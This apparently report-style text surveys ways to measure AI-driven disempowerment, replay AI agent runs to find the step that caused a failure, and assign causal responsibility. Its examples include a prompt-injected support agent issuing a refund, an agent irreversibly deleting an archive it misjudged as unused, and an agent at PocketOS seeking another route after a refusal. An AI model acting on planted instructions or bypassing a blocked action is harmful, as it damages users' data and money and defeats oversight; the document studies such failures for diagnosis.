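Labour's share of GDP is the easiest measure to track. Kulveit and colleagues note that it has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century, so a large fall would stand out. But it doesn't measure who makes decisions. A company could keep all its staff and have them sign off whatever an AI system recommends, and labour's share wouldn't move. It could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The share of corporate decisions made "mainly" by AI is a more direct measure, but whoever compiles it has to work out, across thousands of companies, whether staff are making decisions or just approving the AI's recommendations.

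The indicators can also move in opposite directions. If a government taxed AI companies heavily and distributed the money to households, people's spending power would recover, which would look like a gain in economic influence. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so people's political influence might shrink. Combining the indicators into a single index could hide such a loss.

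Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations between individual users and Anthropic's Claude for signs that the user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though a change in who submitted ratings could partly explain it. Users rated these moderate or severe cases more positively than average, which suggests that satisfaction surveys would be a poor way to detect the problem.

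These data cover single conversations and mostly the potential for harm, so they can't show whether people as a whole have less say over the economy or the state. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these societal systems have no external reference point for how well they serve people. This is a harder form of the baseline problem from the storage case, because there is no second society without AI to compare with.

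A more direct measure would reverse the causal test and check whether institutions change their behaviour when people change what they want. Nobody can run that experiment on a whole country, but researchers could study places where public opinion has shifted and check whether policy responds less to the shift where AI systems do more of the government's work. Those places would also differ in many other ways, so the result would be only an estimate.

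## Finding which step caused an outcome by re-running the agent

An average effect covers many runs, but after a loss people usually want to know where one particular run went wrong. Most begin with the trace, the record of what the agent saw and did at each step. In the storage case, at step 2 the agent judged the archive to be unused, and the deletion at step 3 only carried out that judgement. Step 3 still looks like the mistake, because the trace shows the deletion there.

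In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the refund step would be a mistake because it follows mechanically from the decision to pay, and blaming the confirmation would be a bigger mistake because it comes after the refund.

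### Why reading a trace is weak evidence

A step that looks wrong may not have caused the failure, because agents correct some of their own errors and some faulty steps only pass on an earlier mistake. Finding a mistake in a failed run also doesn't show how often the same mistake occurs in runs that succeed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, mention a widely used list of failure types whose creators found that failures to verify results "appear frequently even in successful runs".

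Pakhomov and Nijkamp made a similar mistake themselves and reported it. In thousands of runs where a planted attack had led an agent to do something unsafe, they found that 84.9% of the attacks had arrived in data from outside services. But 84.6% of the test tasks they had labelled delivered the attack that way to begin with, so the high share isn't evidence that agents trust such data more. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that the delivery route made any difference.

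The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, tests how well language models can find a faulty step by reading. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 58 come from a hand-built team and 126 from teams that software put together (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*). Experts reviewed each run in several rounds until they agreed on the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition is counterfactual, but the experts applied it by judgement, without re-running the agents.

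The first results were poor, with the best method identifying the right step about 14% of the time. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, the benchmark's original methods reached at most 6.9% on the hand-built team's runs, where random guessing gets 4.2%. On the other runs, they reached at most 17.8%, slightly below the 19.1% for guessing, which is more likely to succeed there because those runs are much shorter.

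Accuracy has since improved a good deal. Liao and colleagues, who trace how errors spread from step to step, found the labelled step in 32.8% of the hand-built team's runs and 50.0% of the others. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a model's internal activations instead of its written answers, reached 33.3% and 45.4%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) outperformed the ten earlier methods re-run under the same conditions, while processing far less text. The exact ranking means little, because a score of one third on 58 runs has a 95% interval from about 22% to 46%. Stronger models alone don't seem to be enough to improve accuracy. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, and three newer models did worse in the same set-up, though the method may just suit GPT-4o.

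Low scores may partly reflect the labels, since a failed run can often be repaired at more than one point. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor from 2026, avoids this problem by introducing an error at a known step. Its developers replayed the opening of a successful run exactly, injected the error and let the agent continue, which gave them 12,326 failed runs. Scores on its text runs are much higher. Jin and colleagues report 64% for GPT-5.6 Luna when it reads one step at a time, and 91% for their own method after training on part of the benchmark.

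However, an injected error can be recognisable without any understanding of the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of each step separately, so it couldn't compare steps. It still found 100% of the injected errors in one agent system and 95% in another. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs, because of how the developers had inserted the error. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these runs scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without that training scored 56% to 59%, but lost at most 9 points.

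Xu and Gao didn't test Jin and colleagues' method, but it finds 91% of injected errors and less than half of natural ones, so it has probably learned to recognise injection to some extent. Its training data also differed between the two benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap.

A method can also match the label using only a step's position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step matched the label in 88% of one set of failed airline tasks and 96% of a set of retail tasks. Some of those runs had only one step. Someone assessing a real loss has no such label, and can learn more by running the agent again.

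### Redrawing a step many times

Re-running means restoring an agent to an earlier step, changing or redrawing that step, and letting the agent continue. Shah's software treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each action depends on everything the agent has seen so far. An assessor would use it as follows:

1. Record the exact state before every step, including the standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the full message history. Record each action and its result too.
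2. Write a rule that scores the outcome, such as 1 if the customer records are gone and 0 if they survive. Shah prefers a rule to a language model's verdict, which would add noise.
3. Restore the state before one step and intervene on that step.
4. Let the agent continue to the end many times, since the same model can choose differently each time.
5. Compare the share of bad outcomes with what happened in the original run, and report confidence intervals.

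Shah offers five interventions:

| Intervention | Example from the storage case |
|---|---|
| Redraw the agent's action | Let the agent judge the archive again |
| Force a particular action | Make the agent compress the archive at step 3 |
| Replace a tool's result | Show a file list that marks the archive as the only copy |
| Edit the history | Remove an earlier message from what the agent can see |
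| Swap the model | Let a different model take over from step 2 |

Redrawing leaves the situation as it was and shows what else the same agent might have done. The other interventions test specific explanations. For example, an assessor could replace the result of the deletion with a refusal and find out whether the agent gives up or, as at PocketOS, looks for another way in. (Changing the user's instruction would test how far the loss depended on the request, which is a separate matter.)

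Suppose the assessor redraws each step of the invented storage run 100 times, with approval still automatic:

| Step redrawn | Losses in 100 | 95% interval for the loss rate | Reduction from the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the files | 35 | 26% to 45% | 65 points (55 to 74) |
| 2. Judge the archive | 30 | 22% to 40% | 70 points (60 to 78) |
| 3. Delete it | 100 | 96% to 100% | 0 points (0 to 4) |
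| 4. Report the saving | 100 | 96% to 100% | 0 points (0 to 4) |

The intervals for the loss rate are Wilson intervals, which Shah also uses. If *p* is the share of losses in *n* re-runs and *z* is 1.96, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For step 2, the interval is (0.300 + 0.019 ± 0.092) / 1.038, or 0.22 to 0.40. The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give steps 3 and 4 an interval of zero width, but 100 re-runs can't prove that the loss was certain. Because the original run ended in a loss, the reduction is 100% minus the new loss rate, and subtracting the ends of the loss rate's interval from 100% gives the interval for the reduction.

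Listing files at step 1 is harmless, yet redrawing that step prevents almost as many losses as redrawing the judgement at step 2. When step 1 is redrawn, the agent also redoes every later step, and its new judgement at step 2 saves the records. In a long run, many irrelevant early steps could look important for the same reason, so an assessor can't identify the cause from the size of the effect.

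Shah deals with this by looking for the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero. In the storage run, that is step 2. Once the agent made its judgement, it never changed course in 100 attempts.

In the same table, the chance of a loss was 35% before the agent did anything, 30% once it had the actual list of files, and about 100% once it had made the actual judgement. The judgement therefore added about 70 percentage points. The list seems to have lowered the chance by 5 points, but the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 8, so the list may have made no difference.

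### Limits of the point-of-commitment rule

The rule's result can depend on how many times the assessor re-runs the agent. With a standard bootstrap interval, four rescued runs are enough to exclude zero, whether the assessor does 100 runs or 1,000. An assessor who does more runs might therefore place the commitment at a later step, where only one run in 250 is rescued. Setting a minimum effect beforehand, such as ten percentage points, would prevent this.

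A bigger problem is that redrawing can't expose a mistake the agent makes every time. If the agent always misjudged this archive, every re-run would end in a loss, whichever step the assessor redrew. The run would look committed from the start, and the rule would not identify any step as the cause.

The point of commitment is also different from the origin of the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin, where the run first departed from a good course, from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. If the file list had left out the date each file was last opened, the failure would have originated at step 1, but the agent could still have recovered at step 2 by checking.

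Shah tested the method on small artificial models with a known cause, and it found the pivotal step in a three-step example. This is a useful check of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real failures. Redrawing one step at a time is also misleading when two steps cause a failure only together. In those cases, Shah uses Shapley shares to divide the credit.

The amount of computation required is another constraint. The failed runs in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) averaged 66 steps. Redrawing every step of a 66-step run 100 times would take 6,600 continuations and about 220,000 agent steps. An assessor could reduce this by starting with the middle step. If redrawing it never prevents the failure, the run probably became committed to failing earlier. Otherwise, it became committed at that step or later. Repeating this on the remaining half would narrow 66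 steps down to one in about seven batches of 100 continuations, though a batch could miss a step at which the agent only rarely changes course.

### Replacing a step with a better one

An assessor can also replace a step with a corrected version instead of redrawing it. In *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes three small corrections for each step of a failed run. The software then works through the later steps again. A step gets a "causal responsibility score" of 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. If several corrections work, the method keeps the smallest.

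*AgenTracer* also replays failed runs with corrected actions and inserts faults into other runs. Its developers used the results to train a model that finds the faulty step by reading a run. In Liao and colleagues' comparison on Who&When, the model found 21% of the faulty steps in the hand-built team's runs and 37% in the others.

Redrawing shows when the agent could still have avoided the failure by itself, while replacement shows where a correction would have prevented it. At step 3 of the storage run, redrawing the deletion never helps, because an agent that considers the archive unused deletes it every time, but replacing the deletion with a move to cheaper storage would have kept the records. A developer who wants a better agent should therefore work on the judgement at step 2, though a firm that needs a safeguard today can put one at step 3.

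Replacing a step can easily credit a correction with a success that was due to chance. Suppose an assessor "corrects" step 1 of the storage run by rounding the file sizes, which has no effect on the outcome. The agent then decides again whether to keep the archive, and keeps it in 70% of the continuations. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, so this pointless correction would almost always score 1. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that many apparent repairs succeed by chance.

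Canale and Soulis control for this with a placebo. They let the agent continue five times after the corrected action and five times after its own original action, and they subtract one success rate from the other:

causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action

For the pointless correction, both rates would be about 70%, so the causal repair would be about 0. If the assessor instead corrected the judgement at step 2, success might rise from 0% to nearly 100%.

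They tried this on 62 failures in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. They had chosen failures from which the agent rarely recovered unaided, and the placebo success rate averaged 3.5%. Each of 13 models read the failed runs and proposed one corrected action per run. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51 points, but none of the differences between models were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For five of the failures, no model proposed a correction that worked. Forcing a strong model to correct the last step lowered its score by 17 points. That shortcut does well on labelled benchmarks but fails when the score depends on actual outcomes.

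Bonagiri and colleagues did not use such a placebo. They report that their method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but a more basic weakness is that almost two thirds of these repairs (354) were never tested by running the corrected version. Only the programming tasks had software that could execute it. For the arithmetic problems, web searches and medical questions, a model read the trace and predicted whether the correction would have worked.

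### Checking that the restored run matches the original

A re-run is only as reliable as the state it starts from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. They saved snapshots at 24 points and restored each one five times. A fixed set of rules then continued the task in place of a language model, so that variation in a model's output couldn't affect the result. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

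The snapshots did not record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. A program takes these numbers in order from a long sequence that is completely determined by a starting number, called a seed. The live run was already partway through the sequence when the snapshot was taken, but the restored copies all started again from the beginning. They therefore had the same tool failures as one another but different ones from the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, every copy matched the live run. Rebuilding the state by repeating all the recorded steps from the start also worked.

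Comparing copies with one another is therefore a poor test of a snapshot, because they can all share the same error. If they do, running more copies only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Checking only the final results would also have hidden the problem, because the rules retried a failed tool until it worked, so all the runs got the same final grade.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such mismatches change what a language-model agent does. In the storage case, a missing clock would probably matter more than a missing random stream. If the assessor re-runs the task six months later and the agent sees the new date, the archive will look six months older, and the agent might be more likely to consider it unused. Other omissions can be hard to notice. In a second environment, AppWorld, the program ignored the restored database files because it was still using copies in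 memory, and it gave no error message. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses the preliminary question of which reconstructed states from failed AppWorld runs are good enough to analyse.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history:

- Continue the same agent from a restored state with that part of the history removed, replaced or attributed to a different source, and show what changes. Alternatively, use a method that researchers have validated against such experiments.
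- Include a control with the history unedited, and compare it with the live run or with a run rebuilt from the recorded steps.
- Publish the measured rate of agreement, which they call a replay certificate, and choose the pass mark in advance.

How a restored run must match the live run depends on the claim. To support a claim about one exact sequence of events, the restored run must reproduce that sequence, including its random numbers. For a claim about rates, such as 30 losses in 100, restored and live runs only need to produce similar rates.

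This is a sensible standard, but few researchers meet it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no replay certificate in any of the earlier re-running methods they reviewed, including Shah's, and they acknowledge that their own two measurements don't apply the standard either. Canale and Soulis come fairly close. Before each intervention, they repeat the recorded actions and check that every result matches the record byte for byte. They can do this because their simulated retailer is deterministic.

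The certificate matters more when the effect is small. A faulty snapshot could easily account for the 5 points between steps 1 and 2, but it would have to be very misleading to account for the jump from 30 to 100 losses in the storage run.

### What nobody can re-run

Many agents use a model that runs on a provider's computers, and its answers may vary even when the request is identical. Shah notes that this happens even with the randomness setting at zero, because of rounding in the arithmetic and differences in how many requests the provider processes together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. The hosted sample is tiny, but it suggests that exact repetition may be impossible for many commercial agents. Redrawing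 still works despite this variation because it estimates rates, but it requires the original model. If the provider has updated or withdrawn that model since the loss, the assessor would be testing a different agent.

Real side effects are another obstacle, since nobody can refund a customer or delete an archive 100 times as an experiment. Shah's demonstrations use only imitation tools. An imitation tool can return recorded results while the agent repeats its earlier actions, but once the agent tries something new, somebody has to make up the result. In the storage case, a more careful agent might open the archive at step 2 before judging it. The archive's contents no longer exist, so the assessor would have to create a substitute. If the substitute looked too obviously like customer records, the agent would keep it more often than it would have kept the real archive, and 30 losses in 100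 would be an underestimate.

People's decisions are the hardest part of a run to repeat. The engineer now knows what happened, and a language model playing her part would not answer as she would have. We can only estimate her decision from past ones, and there may be few of those. If she had refused 8 of 10 similar requests, the 95% interval for her refusal rate would be 49% to 94%. With manual approval, the chance of losing the records in this run could then have been from 6% to 51%, and re-running the agent more times would not narrow that range.

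## Dividing causal responsibility among several contributors

Re-running the storage agent traced the loss to its judgement at step 2. But the loss also depended on the agent not needing anyone's approval and on the archive not having been copied. To work out how much each of these contributed, an assessor first needs a reliable way to identify causes. The but-for test can fail at this when more than one factor could have produced the outcome.

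*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes an arsonist who drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes. Either one alone would have burned the forest down, so removing just the match or just the lightning would not have prevented the fire. By the but-for test, neither caused it.

Pre-emption is harder to handle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, even though the bottle would have broken without her throw.

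The storage firm could run into both problems. If either of two reviewers can release a deletion and both do, neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. If the agent deletes the archive at noon, but a scheduled script would have deleted it at midnight anyway, the agent doesn't count as a cause either.

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulated automated procedures that handle payment problems while messages between financial systems go missing or arrive late. In 70 test episodes, Sharma planted two faults that were each enough to cause a loss. Repairing one fault at a time didn't identify the cause in any of these episodes. When the simulator generated faults at random, 320 episodes had fault-related losses. In 5.6% of those, no single repair made any difference, but repairing all the faults did.

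### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the idea behind the but-for test but let the assessor apply it under altered circumstances, called a contingency. In their 2005 definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome, relative to a causal model, if it meets four conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened. A match that nobody dropped can't have caused the fire.
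2. Under some contingency, changing the event prevents the outcome. If there had been no lightning, the forest would have burned with the match and survived without it.
3. Under that contingency, the outcome still happens if the event stays as it was. This must remain true if the assessor imposes only part of the contingency, or puts other variables on the path to the outcome back to their actual values. The match alone still burns the forest.
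4. The event contains nothing superfluous. "Dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause, because dropping the match is enough.

Both the match and the lightning pass. The third condition rules out Billy's throw. If Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on his throw, so he meets the second condition. But his rock didn't actually hit the bottle, and the third condition lets the assessor restore that fact. With no throw from Suzy and no hit from Billy, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw, unlike Suzy's, is not a cause.

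This only works if the model includes a variable for whose rock hit. In a model that records only the throws and the broken bottle, the two children are indistinguishable, so both count as causes. Halpern concludes that anyone who claims pre-emption needs evidence that would look different if the other candidate had been the cause, such as which side a bullet entered. For the storage firm, the evidence might be a log entry showing that the midnight script found nothing to delete.

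*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a newer and simpler version. It replaces the second and third conditions with a single requirement that changing the event must prevent the outcome while some other variables stay at their actual values. The assessor can no longer suppose that the lightning didn't strike, so the match alone is not a cause of the fire. The match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause".

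Neither version always matches common sense. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the intended victim's coffee, but the assassin has changed his mind and adds no poison. By the four conditions, the antidote caused the victim to survive, because it would have been decisive if the assassin had gone ahead. The equations have the same form as those for the match and the lightning, so a definition based only on equations can't treat the two cases differently. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock therefore also rank situations by how normal they are, and they consider only contingencies that lead to a situation at least as normal as the actual one.

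This helps with omissions. Anyone at the storage firm could have copied the archive, so in a model that included the whole staff, every employee's failure to do so would be a cause of the loss. If the model treats leaving other people's jobs alone as normal, only the failure of the person in charge of backups is a cause. However, as Halpern acknowledges, a modeller can then clear anyone by choosing a convenient ranking. He suggests taking the ranking from laws, contracts and accepted conventions. That is sensible, but it helps less with a new practice such as letting agents delete files, where people still disagree about what is normal.

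### The legal test: a necessary element of a sufficient set

Lawyers have their own solution to the problem of two sufficient causes, the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré introduced and Richard Wright developed. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that were together sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it.

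In the case with two reviewers, the agent's misjudgement, the missing copy and one reviewer's release are together sufficient for the loss. The misjudgement and the missing copy are not sufficient without the release, so that reviewer's release is a cause. The same argument applies to the other reviewer's release.

Pre-emption is harder to handle. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. "Claire poisoned the tea" and "Pamela drank it" look like a sufficient set, which would make Claire's act a cause of death. Wright replies that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, since Pamela dies either way. He also asks where the list of conditions would stop, since it might have to include that Pamela had no immunity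 and that nobody gave her an antidote.

Halpern is comparing the test with a definition he co-wrote, but his criticism seems right. Wright's answer depends on how the poison works, which a causal model can set out explicitly. For most losses, where no cause pre-empted another, the two approaches will probably give the same result.

Both also depend on what the people involved could have done. In one of Wright's examples, one factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause harm. If the first factory could only discharge 15 units or nothing, the second factory is not a cause, because its 13 units never make a difference. If the first could have discharged 4 units, the second factory's 13 would have made a difference, so it counts as a cause.

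### Degree of responsibility

All these tests give a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the answer into a number from 0 to 1:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. Five supporters would have to switch, making it 6 to 5, before any other supporter's vote decided the result. So *k* is 5, and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every supporter's vote is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1.

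In the invented case, either reviewer can release the deletion, and both do. One reviewer's decision would matter only if the other refused, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the system needed both releases, each reviewer would have a degree of 1. The agent's misjudgement and the missing copy have a degree of 1 in both versions, because the loss depends directly on each of them.

These degrees are not shares of a total, so they need not add up to 1. In the version where either reviewer is enough, they add up to 3. Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The only voter in a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, although the second could reasonably say that 99 other people voted the same way.

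Under this measure, a firm could also dilute everyone's responsibility by adding careless reviewers. If any one of ten reviewers can release a deletion and all ten do, each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/10. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law often rejects such dilution and holds a wrongdoer fully responsible even if someone else also caused the injury.

Other formulas are possible. Halpern considers 1/2ᵏ, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election 1/32 instead of 1/6. He cites experiments in which people assigned responsibility roughly as the original formula does, and later ones in which people also considered how many different ways someone could have become decisive.

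Pre-emption also makes the degree of responsibility ambiguous. Suzy's degree is 1 if the assessor may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If that is too far-fetched because Billy never misses, the assessor has to imagine instead that he didn't throw, and her degree falls to 1/2. An agent that deleted an archive at noon, before a script was due to delete it at midnight, would have the same two possible scores.

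### When one action depends on another

In these examples, nobody's vote or release depends on anyone else's. An AI agent's next step usually depends on what it and others have just done, and in such sequences the standard definitions can identify strange causes. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example with another bodyguard, who puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

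A bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, an assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. By the newer Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice of the water is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. An engineer would be in the same position if she locked one of two archives and an agent that needed space deleted whichever one was unlocked.

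Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a different procedure:

1. Find a smallest set of actions that, if changed together, would have prevented the outcome.
2. For each action in the set, check what its agent knew when it acted, and what it would have known in the altered history.
3. If the information is the same, the action is part of the cause. If it differs, the action is only part of the contingency, because the agent would have been making a different decision.

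Changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim, so it forms a smallest set by itself and the bodyguard drops out.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that an agent can reduce its own degree of responsibility by planning a backup. Suppose an assassin poisons the water and would have tried again later if the water had still been clean. Saving the victim means changing both decisions, so the assassin's degree is 1/2, compared with 1 for an assassin with no backup plan. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that looks for another route whenever something blocks a deletion would seem less responsible than one that gives up. They correct this by not counting an agent's own contingent actions, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

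To see how much these details matter, the researchers simulated a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes. In 250 games that one team had failed to win, they worked out which of its plays had caused the failure. In six-round games, where the team made 12 plays, the newer Halpern-Pearl definition misclassified at least two plays as causes in at least half the games, and the but-for test misclassified at least three. Correcting the causes changed the two players' combined degrees of responsibility by a maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated them.

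Those percentages come from the most affected games, and a play counts as misclassified only by the researchers' own criteria. The experiment therefore shows how much depends on the choice of definition, but not which definition is right. Even with a single definition, in one five-round game that ended in a 0–0 draw and had 19 combinations of cause and contingency, most of the responsibility shifted from one player to the other as the researchers considered more information about those combinations.

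The simulation also required knowledge of every player's strategy and every random draw. Nobody has that information about a language-model agent, so an assessor would have to re-run the agent to estimate what it would have done.

### Blame, belief and cost

A degree of responsibility depends on what happened, whatever the people involved knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone believed before acting:

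degree of blame = sum of (probability of each situation × degree of responsibility in it)

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each shooter thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

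Suppose one of the two storage reviewers believes there is a 60% chance that another copy of the archive exists. If there isn't one, she thinks her colleague is equally likely to release or refuse the deletion. Her release then has three possible results:

| Situation | Probability | Her responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy exists, so there is no loss | 0.6 | 0 |
| No copy, and her colleague refuses | 0.2 | 1 |
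| No copy, and her colleague also releases it | 0.2 | 1/2 |

Her degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.3. If she should have checked the backup register and would have found no copy, the figure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2, or 0.75. After the loss, once she knows that her colleague released it too, the figure is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used each of these three states of knowledge: what someone believed, what they should have believed, and what they believed afterwards.

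Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness also considers whether avoiding the harm would have been costly. They mention a man who could have saved someone only by giving up his own life, and whom we don't usually blame for failing to. To compare an action with an alternative, they calculate:

blameworthiness = (*p* − *p*′) × (*N* − (*c*′ − *c*)) / *N*

Here *p* is the probability of the bad outcome under the chosen action and *c* is the cost of that action, while *p*′ and *c*′ are the same quantities for the alternative. A negative difference counts as 0. *N* sets how much cost matters and must be larger than the cost of any available action.

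For the storage engineer, the chosen action is automatic approval and the alternative is to review each deletion. Leaving disk failures aside, the loss has a probability of 0.35 with automatic approval and 0.07 with review, because she would stop four fifths of the mistakes. If automatic approval costs nothing, review costs 2 units of effort and *N* is 10, her blameworthiness is:

(0.35 − 0.07) × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224

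The result depends heavily on *N*. It would be about 0.09 with an *N* of 3 and about 0.27 with an *N* of 100. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective and varies with the situation.

The score of 0.224 also comes from comparing automatic approval only with review. Her overall blameworthiness is the highest score across all the alternatives she had. If she could have made a backup first for 1 unit of effort, and this would have removed the risk, her score would be 0.35 × 0.9, or 0.315. The easy precaution she overlooked would therefore count for more than the laborious review.

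The formula's score doesn't depend on whether the loss happened, so an engineer at another firm who made the same choice and got lucky would have the same score. That seems fair as a judgement of the decision, but it means the score can't be a share of the damage. The score also doesn't include intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately.

This approach has difficulty with groups. If many fishermen overfish and the stock collapses, restraint by any one of them would have made almost no difference, so each has very low blameworthiness, even though the blameworthiness of the group as a whole is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measures could help divide the group's blame among its members, but they leave the details to future research.

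### Shapley shares

Researchers who want shares that add up to a total usually use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. The method adds contributors one at a time and measures how much the outcome changes with each addition. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of the changes it makes over all possible orders.

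If two factors are both necessary for a loss, the loss appears when the second one is added. Each factor is second in half of the possible orders, so each gets half of the responsibility.

Shah tested this on an artificial agent with three steps, whose run ended badly only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for the third. The total was 0.909, close to the correct value of 0.91. The total is less than 1 because a redone step went wrong 30% of the time, so the run would still have failed 9% of the time if the agent had redone both steps. Redoing either step alone, with the other still bad, would have reduced the chance of failure by 0.7. Adding those two effects gives 1.4, which counts much of the same harm twice.

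The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility often disagree:

| Situation | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors, both necessary | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Two factors, either sufficient | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Three factors, all necessary | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Supporters in an 11–0 vote | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |
| Supporters in a 6–5 vote | 1 each | 1/6 each |
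| A misjudgement, plus a release by either of two reviewers | 1 for the misjudgement, 1/2 for each reviewer | 2/3 for the misjudgement, 1/6 for each reviewer |

The Shapley shares in the top two rows are identical, even though the two cases call for different fixes. If both releases are necessary for the loss, making either reviewer more careful would prevent it, but if either release is sufficient, improving only one reviewer achieves nothing. A firm deciding what to fix would therefore learn more from the degrees of responsibility.

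Shapley values also need a baseline. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts the NESS test to situations involving chance. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If both had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, and they would still have crashed with probability 0.12. That 0.12 is the baseline, which leaves 0.88 to divide. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was better able to stop.

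Mu and Najib compare each car with the best it could have done. Shah compares each step with what the same agent would typically do if it tried again. A mistake that the agent always makes would therefore get a share of 0 under Shah's method, but it could get a large share under Mu and Najib's. The comparison with the best available behaviour seems more useful for judging a product, although someone has to decide what that behaviour is.

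The calculation takes more computation as the number of contributors grows, because each additional one doubles the number of groups to evaluate. Twenty contributors form more than a million groups. Shah and Sharma both randomly sample the possible orders when there are too many to check. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a continuous version of the Shapley value for very large populations of agents. Teams of language-model agents require further computation, since many methods have to change the team and run it again to find out what each group of agents would have achieved. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this approach.

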